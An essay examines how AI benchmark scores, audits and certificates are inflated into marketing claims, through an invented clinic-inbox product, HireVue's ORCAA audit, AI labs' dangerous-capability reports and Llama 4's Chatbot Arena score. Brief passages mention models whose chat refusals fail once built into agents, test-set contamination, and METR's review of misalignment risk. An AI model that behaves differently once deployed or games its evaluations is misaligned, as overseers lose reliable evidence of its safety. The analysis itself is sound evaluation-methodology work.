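# How evaluation certifications become marketing claims, and safeguards against this

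## What a certificate states and what an advertisement makes of it

Companies that sell technical products often run well-known tests on them, or pay outsiders to examine them, and use the results to win customers. The practice is old and much of it is useful. Electrical goods carry safety marks, computer makers publish speed scores, and software firms give prospective clients a security report. Sellers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do the same with benchmark scores, audits and certificates. Problems start when buyers see the name of a test on a sales page but not its result. They assume that somebody competent has checked the product, and they have no easy way to learn what the check covered.

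### The terms

An evaluation is any procedure that tests a system or organisation and yields a result, such as dropping a phone onto concrete 26 times and counting the cracks. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring rules, which let people compare systems. For example, a magazine might have ten laptops convert the same video and rank them by time. In an audit, an examiner (usually an outsider) checks a system or organisation against stated questions or criteria, as when an inspector compares a hospital's drug register with the bottles on the shelf.

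The remaining terms describe statements made after the checking. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, define them in *Conformity assessment* (2020). Certification is a statement by a third party, independent of the provider, that a product or organisation has fulfilled specified requirements. For example, a testing institute certifies a model of bicycle helmet when it declares that the model meets an impact standard. In accreditation, a national body examines the institute and recognises it as competent and impartial to certify helmets.

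ISO/IEC uses "attestation" for any statement that specified requirements have been met, including one that a company makes about its own product. Accountants use the word more narrowly, for an auditor's signed opinion on what a company has stated about itself. The SOC 2 report that many software buyers ask for is an attestation in the accountants' sense. In it, a cloud company describes its security controls, and an accountant gives an opinion on the description.

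Everyday advertising blurs these distinctions. The phrase "ISO certified" is misleading because ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Outside bodies issue the certificates, and ISO forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a check by an outside consultant still counts as the provider's own if the consultant works on the provider's behalf and under its control. A certificate is also weaker than a warranty because, according to the same vocabulary, it does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee.

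### From the test log to the sales page

Sorrel is an invented product that reads the messages patients send to a clinic and flags the urgent ones. In March 2026 its maker pays a laboratory to run Sorrel 2.1 through the Clinic Inbox Test, which is also invented. The test consists of 1,000 typed messages in English from adult patients, 200 of which a panel of doctors judged urgent. To pass, a product must flag at least 180 of the 200. At its highest sensitivity setting, Sorrel flags 184 of them and raises 120 false alarms among the other 800 messages.

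| Stage | What a reader finds there | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Test log | All 1,000 messages, Sorrel's answer to each, the version and settings | Nothing yet |
| Result | "184 of 200: pass" | The 16 missed messages and their content, the false alarms, the test conditions |
| Report | The result with misses and false alarms, version, setting, type of message, date, the maker's fee to the laboratory | The individual answers |
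| Badge | "Clinic Inbox Certified", with a tick | Version, conditions, failure rate, date, who paid |
| Sales page | "Independently certified: no urgent message overlooked" | Any hint that a product can pass and still miss messages |

Without the failure rate, a buyer can't distinguish Sorrel, which missed 8 per cent of urgent messages, from a product that missed none, because both would carry the same badge. The pass itself is also uncertain. The sample contained only 200 urgent messages, so a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that Sorrel catches runs from about 87 to 95 per cent, and the true figure could be below the 90 per cent pass mark. Reports often leave such ranges out. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists poor accounting for uncertainty among the gaps in common benchmark reporting, along with unstated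 assumptions and a tendency to confuse different notions of performance.

The conditions matter even more, because the share of alarms that are real depends on how many messages are urgent. In the test, one message in five was urgent and three alarms in five were real. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages a month and only 40 are urgent. At the tested rates, Sorrel will catch about 37 of the 40 and raise about 144 false alarms among the rest. Only about one alarm in five will be real, even though the software is unchanged, and the staff may soon stop checking the alarms.

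The advertisement also leaves out the version and the date. By November the maker may be selling Sorrel 3.0, built on a different language model that the laboratory has not tested. A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate, but the badge stays on the website until somebody removes it. Buyers can look up the current status of accredited certificates under ISO's management standards in a public database, CertSearch, but most AI benchmark scores have no equivalent. The advertisement also omits the fee the maker paid, which would give buyers a reason to ask how the laboratory got the job.

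In this chain, the laboratory reported accurately, the badge left out detail because it had to be short, and only the last line on the sales page is false. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe the same drift in AI, where benchmark results circulate far beyond the conditions that produced them and a limited technical performance becomes public evidence of "reasoning" or "safety". They trace much of the harm to normal practices that each participant could defend.

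### Why the name carries trust

A clinic cannot repeat the Clinic Inbox Test because it lacks the messages, the doctors and the money. Large computer buyers were in the same position in the 1990s, when the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body, ran the standard benchmarks for database systems. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) reports that vendors spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on those tests, and sometimes millions. Hardly any customer would pay that much to check a purchase, so customers relied on whoever had run the test and on the TPC.

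That reliance is reasonable and saves a lot of work. If a test costs $40,000 and 300 clinics each repeat it, they spend $12 million to learn what they could have read in one published result. A vendor that has paid for a hard test and passed it should also be able to tell people. Shanley, writing for the TPC, considered it "quite legitimate" for companies to market good results and to compare them with competitors' results, and the council existed to make objective comparison possible. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar view of AI. Voluntary certification could help buyers navigate the market and push vendors to compete on trustworthiness, provided that it is rigorous and independent enough.

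Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that AI evaluations borrow some of their authority from technical standards. They define a standard as an agreed way of carrying out a technical process, which experts develop and a recognised professional body usually approves. Such standards govern medical devices and food safety, and they gain authority slowly, through committees that balance interests, vote and answer objections. Evaluations in those fields check products against an existing standard. In AI, someone releases an evaluation first, often in isolation and with little concern for conflicts of interest, and companies and officials then speak of it as if it were a standard. This makes its scores seem neutral and backed by expert agreement, although no committee process has established either.

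Abdu and Jacobs stress that the companies that build and sell AI are also leading designers and promoters of its evaluations. This gives a company both a good score for its product and the appearance of authority on whatever the evaluation claims to measure. Their example is OpenAI, which described itself as "leading the way in safety" and cited its own work on child safety, bias and elections, subjects that have their own experts and political disputes.

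Abdu and Jacobs draw on policy documents, testimony and company web pages, which are strong evidence of how people talk about evaluations but weak evidence of how far buyers believe them. They also concede that companies have long used real standards for marketing, and that from around the 1980s small groups of firms wrote standards among themselves to avoid slower and wider deliberation. The word "standard" on a document therefore doesn't show how the document was written.

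Microsoft was both developer and evaluator in *Sales Research Agent and Sales Research Bench* (2026), which reports its AI agent's scores on a benchmark the company created alongside it. The agent is for sales managers. Microsoft called the benchmark "a new standard for enterprise AI evaluation", although the package that would let customers rerun the test and verify the scores was still only planned. There can be good reasons to release a product and a test together. *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI for mental health, notes that a new model may have outgrown existing tests or have abilities that none of them cover. But it raises a concern about cases where the new model also scores highest on the new test, since its developers probably had access to the test during training and could optimise for it.

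### Benchmarketing, audit-washing and safetywashing

Shanley used "benchmarketing", a word already current in the computer industry, for the gap between an objective benchmark result and the marketing claims a company bases on it. It would be benchmarketing if Sorrel's maker used the product's genuine score of 184 out of 200 to call it "the most accurate inbox assistant on the market". The practice is common in AI launches. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), a paper written for social scientists, describes the benchmark system as "nearly indistinguishable" from other industries' advertising, because every new model is released with some test on which its maker can call it the state of the art.

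Audit-washing, which doesn't require a score, is when a company commissions an audit and lets the mere fact of it suggest accountability that the audit does not support. Goodman and Tréhu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, published by the German Marshall Fund in 2022, examines the practice. Suppose an auditor checks only that Sorrel's maker has a written complaints policy. The maker then puts "Independently audited for patient safety" on its sales page, although nobody has examined how the product treats patients. Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices* summarizes Goodman and Tréhu's argument that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst can deflect attention from the harm it should have exposed, or even excuse it. They propose common standards for what auditors examine at each stage of development and deployment.

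In safetywashing, the fault lies in the property that a company claims. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed the word by analogy with greenwashing, for companies that misleadingly present themselves or their projects as doing more for AI safety than they do. This can happen without an audit or a benchmark, but benchmarks make it easier. To measure how much easier, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. They extracted the first principal component, the single weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most, and used it as each model's capability score. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by safety benchmark score and computed the correlation between the two rankings.

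Scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that developers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7 per cent correlation with general ability. The general-ability tests had an average correlation of only 67.5 per cent with one another. A company could therefore train a larger model, raise its "alignment" score, and advertise progress on safety without having done any work specific to safety.

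This shows that safetywashing is possible, but not that anyone has done it. A more capable model may well cause fewer accidents, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. An accusation of safetywashing is also harder to settle than the other two. A critic can check an advertisement against a benchmark result or an audit report, but researchers disagree about what makes AI safe, and people can end up using "safetywashing" for any safety work they think is unimportant.

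### Claims that could turn out wrong

Sorrel's maker risks little by claiming that "Sorrel keeps patients safe," because no test result would contradict it. If the product misses a heart attack, the maker can answer that patients are safer on the whole. The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim falsifiable when some possible observation would show it to be false. "In the Clinic Inbox Test of March 2026, Sorrel 2.1 at its highest sensitivity flagged at least 180 of 200 urgent messages" is falsifiable, because a count of 179 would have shown it to be false.

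For this to work, the laboratory has to set the pass mark of 180 before it sees the result. A maker that learns the score first and then announces a pass mark of 184 has run no risk of failing. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, too, the auditor's requirements exist before the audit begins, and the auditor can find that a product does not meet them. If every applicant is bound to pass, a certificate carries no information about the product.

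Outsiders also need to be able to check the test log, including the version, the settings and Sorrel's answers. Without it, they have no way to contradict the claim. But if the test questions are published too, developers can train the next product on them, and the test then measures memory. One way to avoid this is to keep the questions secret and have a body other than the vendor run the test. NIST launched a similar programme in 2026, using test data that the models cannot see in advance, as reported in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Everyone else must then trust NIST's account of the run, unless a second qualified examiner can inspect the log.

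A falsifiable claim can still be trivial. If the pass mark had been 20 messages out of 200, Sorrel could have failed in principle, but the certificate would be worth nothing to a clinic. A buyer therefore has to judge the criterion as well as the result, and official guidance on AI testing is still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". It covers choosing a benchmark, running the test and reporting the results. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, covers running evaluations but excludes the interpretation of results, which is the step at which 184 out of 200 becomes "no urgent message overlooked".

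## Claims that reach further than the test

A company can overstate a test result by applying it to something the testers never examined, such as another product or a later version. Readers rarely notice, because the result is genuine, its figures are unchanged, and the company can produce the report to prove it.

### How a finding grows

The simplest case is treating a result for one use as if it applied to a whole product line. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls this "portfolio blindness". A leading AI developer runs many systems at once, including versions adapted for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled and still miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

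Averages can mislead in the same way within a single product. US guidelines on hiring include a "four-fifths rule", which treats a group as adversely affected if its pass rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Suppose a vendor tests its screening software on 800 applicants for two jobs, with these invented results:

| Job | Men who pass | Women who pass | Lower rate divided by higher |
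|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 100 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.83 |
| Engineering | 100 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 200 of 400 | 180 of 400 | 0.90 |

The vendor can truthfully advertise a ratio of 0.90, well above the 0.80 line, while the ratio for women who apply for the engineering job is 0.60. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reported on a Stanford study of how real hiring tools can similarly pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

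A result for one version, as with Sorrel 2.1, may not hold for the next. Developers can also leave a model and its version number unchanged but alter the software around it, for example by loosening a filter or letting the model send email. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may be accurate at the time but misleading within days or weeks.

Laboratory results may not hold in ordinary use. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still help with harmful work once a company builds it into an agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own. A test can also measure something other than what the advertisement promises. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites evidence from Meimandi and colleagues that evaluations of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity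 claims people use them to justify.

The largest overstatement is to turn "we found no problem" into "safe". Suppose a laboratory makes 300 attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The laboratory can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1 per cent. With 100,000 similar requests a month, close to 1,000 could still succeed. Even this limit assumes that the 300 attempts resemble what real users will type, and a determined attacker will keep trying until something works.

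### HireVue and its auditor

HireVue sells software that records job applicants answering set questions on video. Employers can watch the recordings or have algorithms score the candidates. According to *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021), only about 20 per cent of customers used the predictive scoring, but it attracted most of the criticism, especially when it drew on facial expressions. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's practices were unfair and deceptive. HireVue denied doing anything illegal. In 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit its algorithms.

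ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only ready-made assessments for hiring people early in their careers, including students on campus. The software scored each candidate on eight competencies, such as adaptability and teamwork, based on video answers and games. Employers invited the highest-ranked candidates to an interview, rejected the lowest-ranked and sent the rest to a human reviewer.

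ORCAA read HireVue's documentation and asked HireVue staff, a customer, a fairness researcher, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the system could fail them. It agreed with HireVue on which concerns were most pressing and what the company would do about them. ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, although HireVue said it had placed no limits on the auditors' access.

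ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and found no operational risks for clients. It also concluded that every assessment complied with the main US fair-hiring standard for race, ethnicity, gender and age. HireVue checked compliance before and during each model's use. For instance, if 75 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women passed, the ratio of women's to men's pass rates was 0.93, which raised no concern. If a gap was both large and statistically significant, HireVue would not release the assessment. If the evidence was inconclusive, it would advise customers not to reject anyone based on the score.

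ORCAA was open about the limits of its review. It had not looked at HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as sales or length of employment. It had asked whether the software's scores matched those from a trained human reviewer or a psychometric test, which doesn't show whether high scorers do the job well. HireVue had compared native with non-native English speakers but had not yet studied regional accents. Employers often had no data on disability, so HireVue could check for bias against disabled candidates only in some cases. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's account of which improvements it had already made. It wrote that this was "not a comprehensive audit" and that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

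HireVue's press release of 12 January 2021 announced the results and quoted the finding as "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" (HireVue, 2021). ORCAA's sentence began with "The assessments", meaning the ones it had audited. Replacing "The" with the company's name made the sentence seem to cover everything HireVue sold. The press release also said that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career hiring, but it called this "a representative use case", although ORCAA had expressly declined to call it representative.

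The company's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), was more careful in *Industry leadership*, a blog post published the same day. Zuloaga wrote that the audit covered "a representative pre-built assessment", which is a narrower claim because an assessment can be typical of the ready-made products but not of the whole business. Zuloaga also mentioned that the use case was challenging. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a hard case because people can learn more from one. Testing a hard case could support a wider claim if the other products raised the same questions in an easier form, but custom assessments raise different questions.

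Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, accused HireVue in *Fast Company* of using "a partial quote and misleading phrasing" to suggest that ORCAA's audit had broadly verified the absence of bias. In the article, which Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, he pointed out that ORCAA had not examined the products that had drawn the criticism, which were those that used facial analysis and those that predicted job performance, though ORCAA did record that HireVue was removing facial features from its older models. Engler could not quote the report to prove this because HireVue had required anyone downloading it to agree not to share it.

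A longer critique, Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, compares ORCAA's audit of HireVue with Northeastern University researchers' audit of Pymetrics, another hiring company. The researchers examined seven models, some chosen at random, using the company's source code and data, and did not tell Pymetrics beforehand what they would check. Their audit is much better evidence for a claim about a whole product line. The critique also slightly overstates ORCAA's account of the HireVue audit, presenting it as unrepresentative when ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily" representative.

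HireVue rejected the charge, telling The Markup that it had made the report publicly available and that the press release had specified the scenario. It said it had been open to a general audit, but ORCAA had asked for a single use case to make the discussion concrete, and the two had chosen one that had "substantial overlap" with the assessments most candidates took. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told VentureBeat that the company had not mischaracterised the results.

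Much of this defence is sound. Few companies commissioned such audits at the time, ORCAA praised HireVue for doing so, and a careful reader of the press release could learn that the audit covered a single use. ORCAA's headline finding was also generous for a review based on documents and interviews. But HireVue gave no figure for the overlap, and the word "representative" contradicted the report. Publishing the report would have answered the criticism better if readers had been free to quote it.

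The wider version of the finding spread anyway. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) reported that HireVue had "passed its audit", although it repeated the caveat about scope. ORCAA had set no pass mark for the audit as a whole. In April 2021, HireVue released a second audit, by the psychologist Richard Landers, which "exposed no weaknesses that critically undermine HireVue's approach" (HireVue, 2021). The press release was headlined "Independent audit affirms the scientific foundation of Hirevue assessments". The headline had some support, since Landers also concluded that HireVue generally met or exceeded industry standards, but finding no critical weaknesses doesn't rule out smaller ones.

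The product has changed since 2020. According to HireVue's *Artificial Intelligence + Hiring*, the company's video assessments now analyse only the transcript of what a candidate says, and its data and algorithms "are audited to check for bias". HireVue has also commissioned newer work, including an audit for race, gender and intersectional bias under New York City's hiring law (HireVue, 2023). A buyer who reads that the algorithms "are audited" still has to find out which audit covered which version.

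In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint that concerns two of the gaps ORCAA had noted. The ACLU filed it for a deaf Native American woman who did not get a promotion at the software company Intuit after a HireVue interview. She alleged that the tool did not subtitle all the spoken questions and could not accurately transcribe her speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025). ACLU (2025) added that speech recognition was likely to work less well for non-white applicants, including speakers of Indigenous dialects of English. These are allegations, and ORCAA had not audited promotions at Intuit. But an employer who had read only the sentence in the press release would have had no reason to ask about accents or disability.

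### Safety claims from AI companies' own tests

The largest AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They publish the results alongside their conclusion that the model is safe enough to release. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks these companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that the reports mostly do not support the conclusions. Often the model scores well, and the company does not explain why such a score indicates safety or what score would have changed its conclusion.

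Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly, for example by withholding tools that real users would have. Meta had concluded from low scores that one of its models lacked dangerous hacking skills. When other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, the score on one set of tests rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Stein-Perlman thought the model was still not dangerous, but Meta could no longer cite low scores as evidence.

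In its April 2025 report on its model o3, OpenAI judged that o3 was "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, but could not yet do so. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, the point at which it can no longer tell strong models apart. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts.

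OpenAI's conclusion may still have been correct. Written questions don't test whether a novice with a chatbot could grow a culture or keep it uncontaminated, so a model could outscore experts on them and still be of little use in a laboratory. But this means that both dangerous and harmless models could score high. Low scores would have been good evidence of safety, since a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to help much with laboratory work. Because its model scored high, OpenAI needed further evidence or argument, and Stein-Perlman was right that the report didn't supply it. By contrast, Stein-Perlman accepted that Google DeepMind's scores on hacking tests were low enough to suggest safety, even though the company had not stated its limit.

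Later reports have answered the criticism only in part. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as high-risk in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system had crossed that threshold. A company that assumes its system is high-risk no longer needs a test to rule that out, but it does have to show that its safeguards work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still found that public information rarely included the exact test conditions or enough detail to tell whether the conclusions applied more widely. The problem also extends beyond biology. In October 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, thought Anthropic was probably right to rate the risk from misaligned models as low, but found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

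### Three remedies

One remedy is for readers to ask what exactly the company claims, what it tested, and what evidence links the two. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), by Olawale Salaudeen and three co-authors, summarises this framework from their paper "Measurement to Meaning". A claim may be about a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or a construct, which they can't, such as intelligence. A high arithmetic score is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

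The framework's main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of hard multiple-choice science questions. A company that reports a high score on it has shown that its model can answer questions of that kind. Companies often also claim that the model is capable of "reasoning", which requires further evidence, such as success on unfamiliar problems with no answers to choose from. The framework can identify missing evidence but does not settle how much would be enough, and specialists may disagree about that. It also depends on the company having published what it tested.

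Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much confidence their work justifies. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to audits of the companies that build the most capable AI:

| Level | The auditor's time and access | What the auditor may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, with some internal documents | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
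| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with deeper access, test logs and staff interviews | Problems in systems it did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with independent teams and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

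They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for these companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with existing technology. Their sample conclusion for AAL-1 includes the length of the evaluation (three weeks) and the type of access, and reports only "no evidence" that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. ORCAA's review of HireVue would fall below AAL-1, the lowest level, because even at that level auditors run their own tests.

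The levels could become a marketing device. They describe how sure the auditor is of its conclusion, even if that conclusion is that a company's safeguards are poor. A company that advertised "audited to AAL-3" without giving the conclusion would invite buyers to mistake the auditor's confidence for a safety rating. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that carry out such evaluations and would gain from more demand for them. That is no reason to dismiss the scheme, but buyers should want independent evidence that the higher levels are worth their price.

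The third remedy is to limit a finding to a defined "evaluation boundary", as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. These organisations are outside bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. They would record the version and components they assessed, the permitted and excluded uses, the people who operate the system or are affected by it, the data and tools that influence it, the controls in place, and whatever the review left out. The finding would not transfer automatically to a new version, customer base or country, and would never apply to a brand or a family of models. For example, if a model both screens job applicants and drafts emails, a finding about one use would not be evidence about the other.

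The rule would be expensive to apply strictly, since AI products change constantly and someone has to decide which changes call for a new review. A company could also choose a boundary that is too narrow to be useful to buyers, or one that is vague. For example, AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, does not define "agent". The rule also binds the verifier more than the advertiser, so the boundary protects buyers only if it appears in the advertisement as well. In 2020, ORCAA drew a clear boundary on the first two pages of its report, but HireVue's press release made claims that went beyond it.

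### Rewriting the HireVue claim

In the press release, HireVue told readers that, according to the audit, its assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. Fairness is a construct. What HireVue had measured, and ORCAA had reviewed, was mainly a criterion: the difference in pass rates between groups. A version that the evidence supports would read:

> In 2020 we paid ORCAA, a consultancy, to review one use of our software, the ready-made assessments that rank candidates for early-career jobs. ORCAA read our documents and interviewed our staff, a customer and outside groups. It concluded that the assessments met the main US fair-hiring standard for race, ethnicity, gender and age. It did not test our models itself, examine our custom assessments or confirm that we had made the changes we promised. We have not finished studying accents, and we often lack the data to check for bias against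 disabled candidates.

HireVue could have published this paragraph in January 2021 and still announced good news. It is too long for a headline or a sales slide, but a sentence nine words longer than the one HireVue used can give the review's date, method and scope: "In 2020 ORCAA reviewed our documents and concluded that our pre-built early-career assessments met the main US fair-hiring standard for race, ethnicity, gender and age."

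## Choosing which results to show

A claim can report a test result accurately and still mislead. Suppose the maker of Sorrel, the invented product that flags urgent messages for clinics, sent the laboratory five versions, which caught 174, 177, 179, 181 and 184 of the 200 urgent messages. The maker then released the fifth and advertised "184 of 200", with the version, date and settings. A clinic that knew about the other four results would trust the figure less.

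The maker could also put Sorrel through three different tests and advertise the best result, or do the same with one test run under several settings. It could enter a published comparison with its rivals and withdraw before the results appear. AI companies face these choices at every launch, and a choice that looks like cherry-picking often has an innocent reason.

### The best of several scores

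Every test score contains some luck, because the same product would score a little differently with other questions or judges. If a product's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around a true mean m with standard deviation s, about two-thirds of them lie within s of m.

Now a company makes ten variants that are all equally good, tests each one once and publishes only the highest score. Any one variant has a 93.3 per cent chance of scoring below m + 1.5s. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933 to the power of 10, or about 50 per cent, so half the time the published score is more than 1.5s too high. The average excess is almost the same. For n variants, the expected best score is m + s × e(n), where

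e(n) = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z, and the integral runs over all values of z.

| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score | Expected published score if m = 1300 and s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1300 |
| 5 | 1.2s | 1312 |
| 10 | 1.5s | 1315 |
| 27 | 2.0s | 1320 |
| 50 | 2.2s | 1322 |

This can reverse the order of two models on a leaderboard. Suppose company A's model has a true score of 1300 and company B's has a true score of 1310, again with s = 10. If each company enters once, A finishes ahead about 24 per cent of the time. If A privately tests ten variants, each with a true score of 1300, and publishes the highest-scoring one, while B still enters once, A finishes ahead about 68 per cent of the time.

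The calculation assumes that luck affects each variant's score independently, which is often only partly true. If all ten variants answer the same questions, an easy set raises all their scores, and picking the best gains nothing from that shared luck. When every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 would cut A's advantage from 15 points to 11.

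The variants may also differ in quality. Then the top scorer probably is better than the rest, and a company that releases it has done sensible engineering. But its score is still too high on average, since the company picked it partly for its luck. A fresh test of the chosen variant alone would remove that bias. (A company that retakes a pass-or-fail test until it passes benefits from luck in the same way.)

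### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

The best-known AI case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The operator turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 of every 100 votes between them.

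When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick, the larger of the two. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a paper that collects Meta's launch claims, records that the score belonged to an "experimental chat" version. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the score put Maverick ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers soon noticed that the downloadable model was a different version.

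The operator published more than 2,000 of the votes and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), it said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the company had customised the first version to please human voters. The downloadable version ranked 32nd on 12 April (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*), although the gaps between neighbouring models were often marginal.

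In Meta's defence, the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online noted, and the announcement did include the word "experimental". But a developer choosing a model would have had to infer from that one word that the score belonged to a version Meta was not releasing.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in a *Financial Times* interview that appeared in January 2026. "Results were fudged a little bit," he said, adding that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is weaker than the admission of manipulation that Branford and Kraft take it to be, because LeCun was criticising the company on his way out and, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, had recently said he had had almost nothing to do with its language models since the first Llama. Meta's own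 announcement confirms that it used a different model for Chatbot Arena, but the evidence for other benchmarks is much weaker.

### Twenty-seven private variants

A few weeks after the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed how much private testing had taken place. The researchers combined several datasets covering 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also sampled live contests from January to March 2025 to see which unnamed models were taking part. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before Llama 4 came out, and 43 including the separate image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

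A provider could see the scores of all its private variants and publish only the score of the model it released. Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's variants, so they could not tell how much Meta had gained. They estimated the benefit by simulation, but gave conflicting figures: about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box, and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. The formula above gives a standard deviation among the variants of about 65 points for the first figure and about 27 for the second. The operator replied that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily. Neither figure is good evidence of what happened on the real leaderboard.

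Their live experiment is more useful. In March 2025 they entered two copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operator that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. They then entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena's *Our response* attributes the difference between the identical copies to ordinary statistical noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. This is correct, because margins of about 20 points either way imply an s of about 10. Two identical entries would then differ by 11 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a company exploits this noise when it publishes the best of many scores. A reader who sees only the ranking would also conclude that one copy was better than the other, because it ranked five places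 higher.

The experiment also suggests that luck explains little of Llama 4's fall. With 27 equally good variants and an s of 10, the top variant's score would be about 20 points too high. In the second experiment, a gap nearly twice that size covered only ten places, while Maverick dropped about thirty. The customisation probably caused most of the drop.

#### The operator's defence

Arena estimated the effect of selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. With 50 variants the expected excess is 2.25s, so s would be about 5, half the value estimated from the identical copies. The two values are compatible if the copies had fewer votes, because the margin of error narrows with more votes.

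Arena also argued that the bias fades after release because new visitors keep voting. Suppose the winning variant's score was 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, and the operator pools those votes with later ones. The excess falls to about 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to about 1 point after 27,000. This is a good defence of the leaderboard as a long-run ranking, but a weaker one of launch advertising, because a company publishes the score on the first day and has no reason to correct it later.

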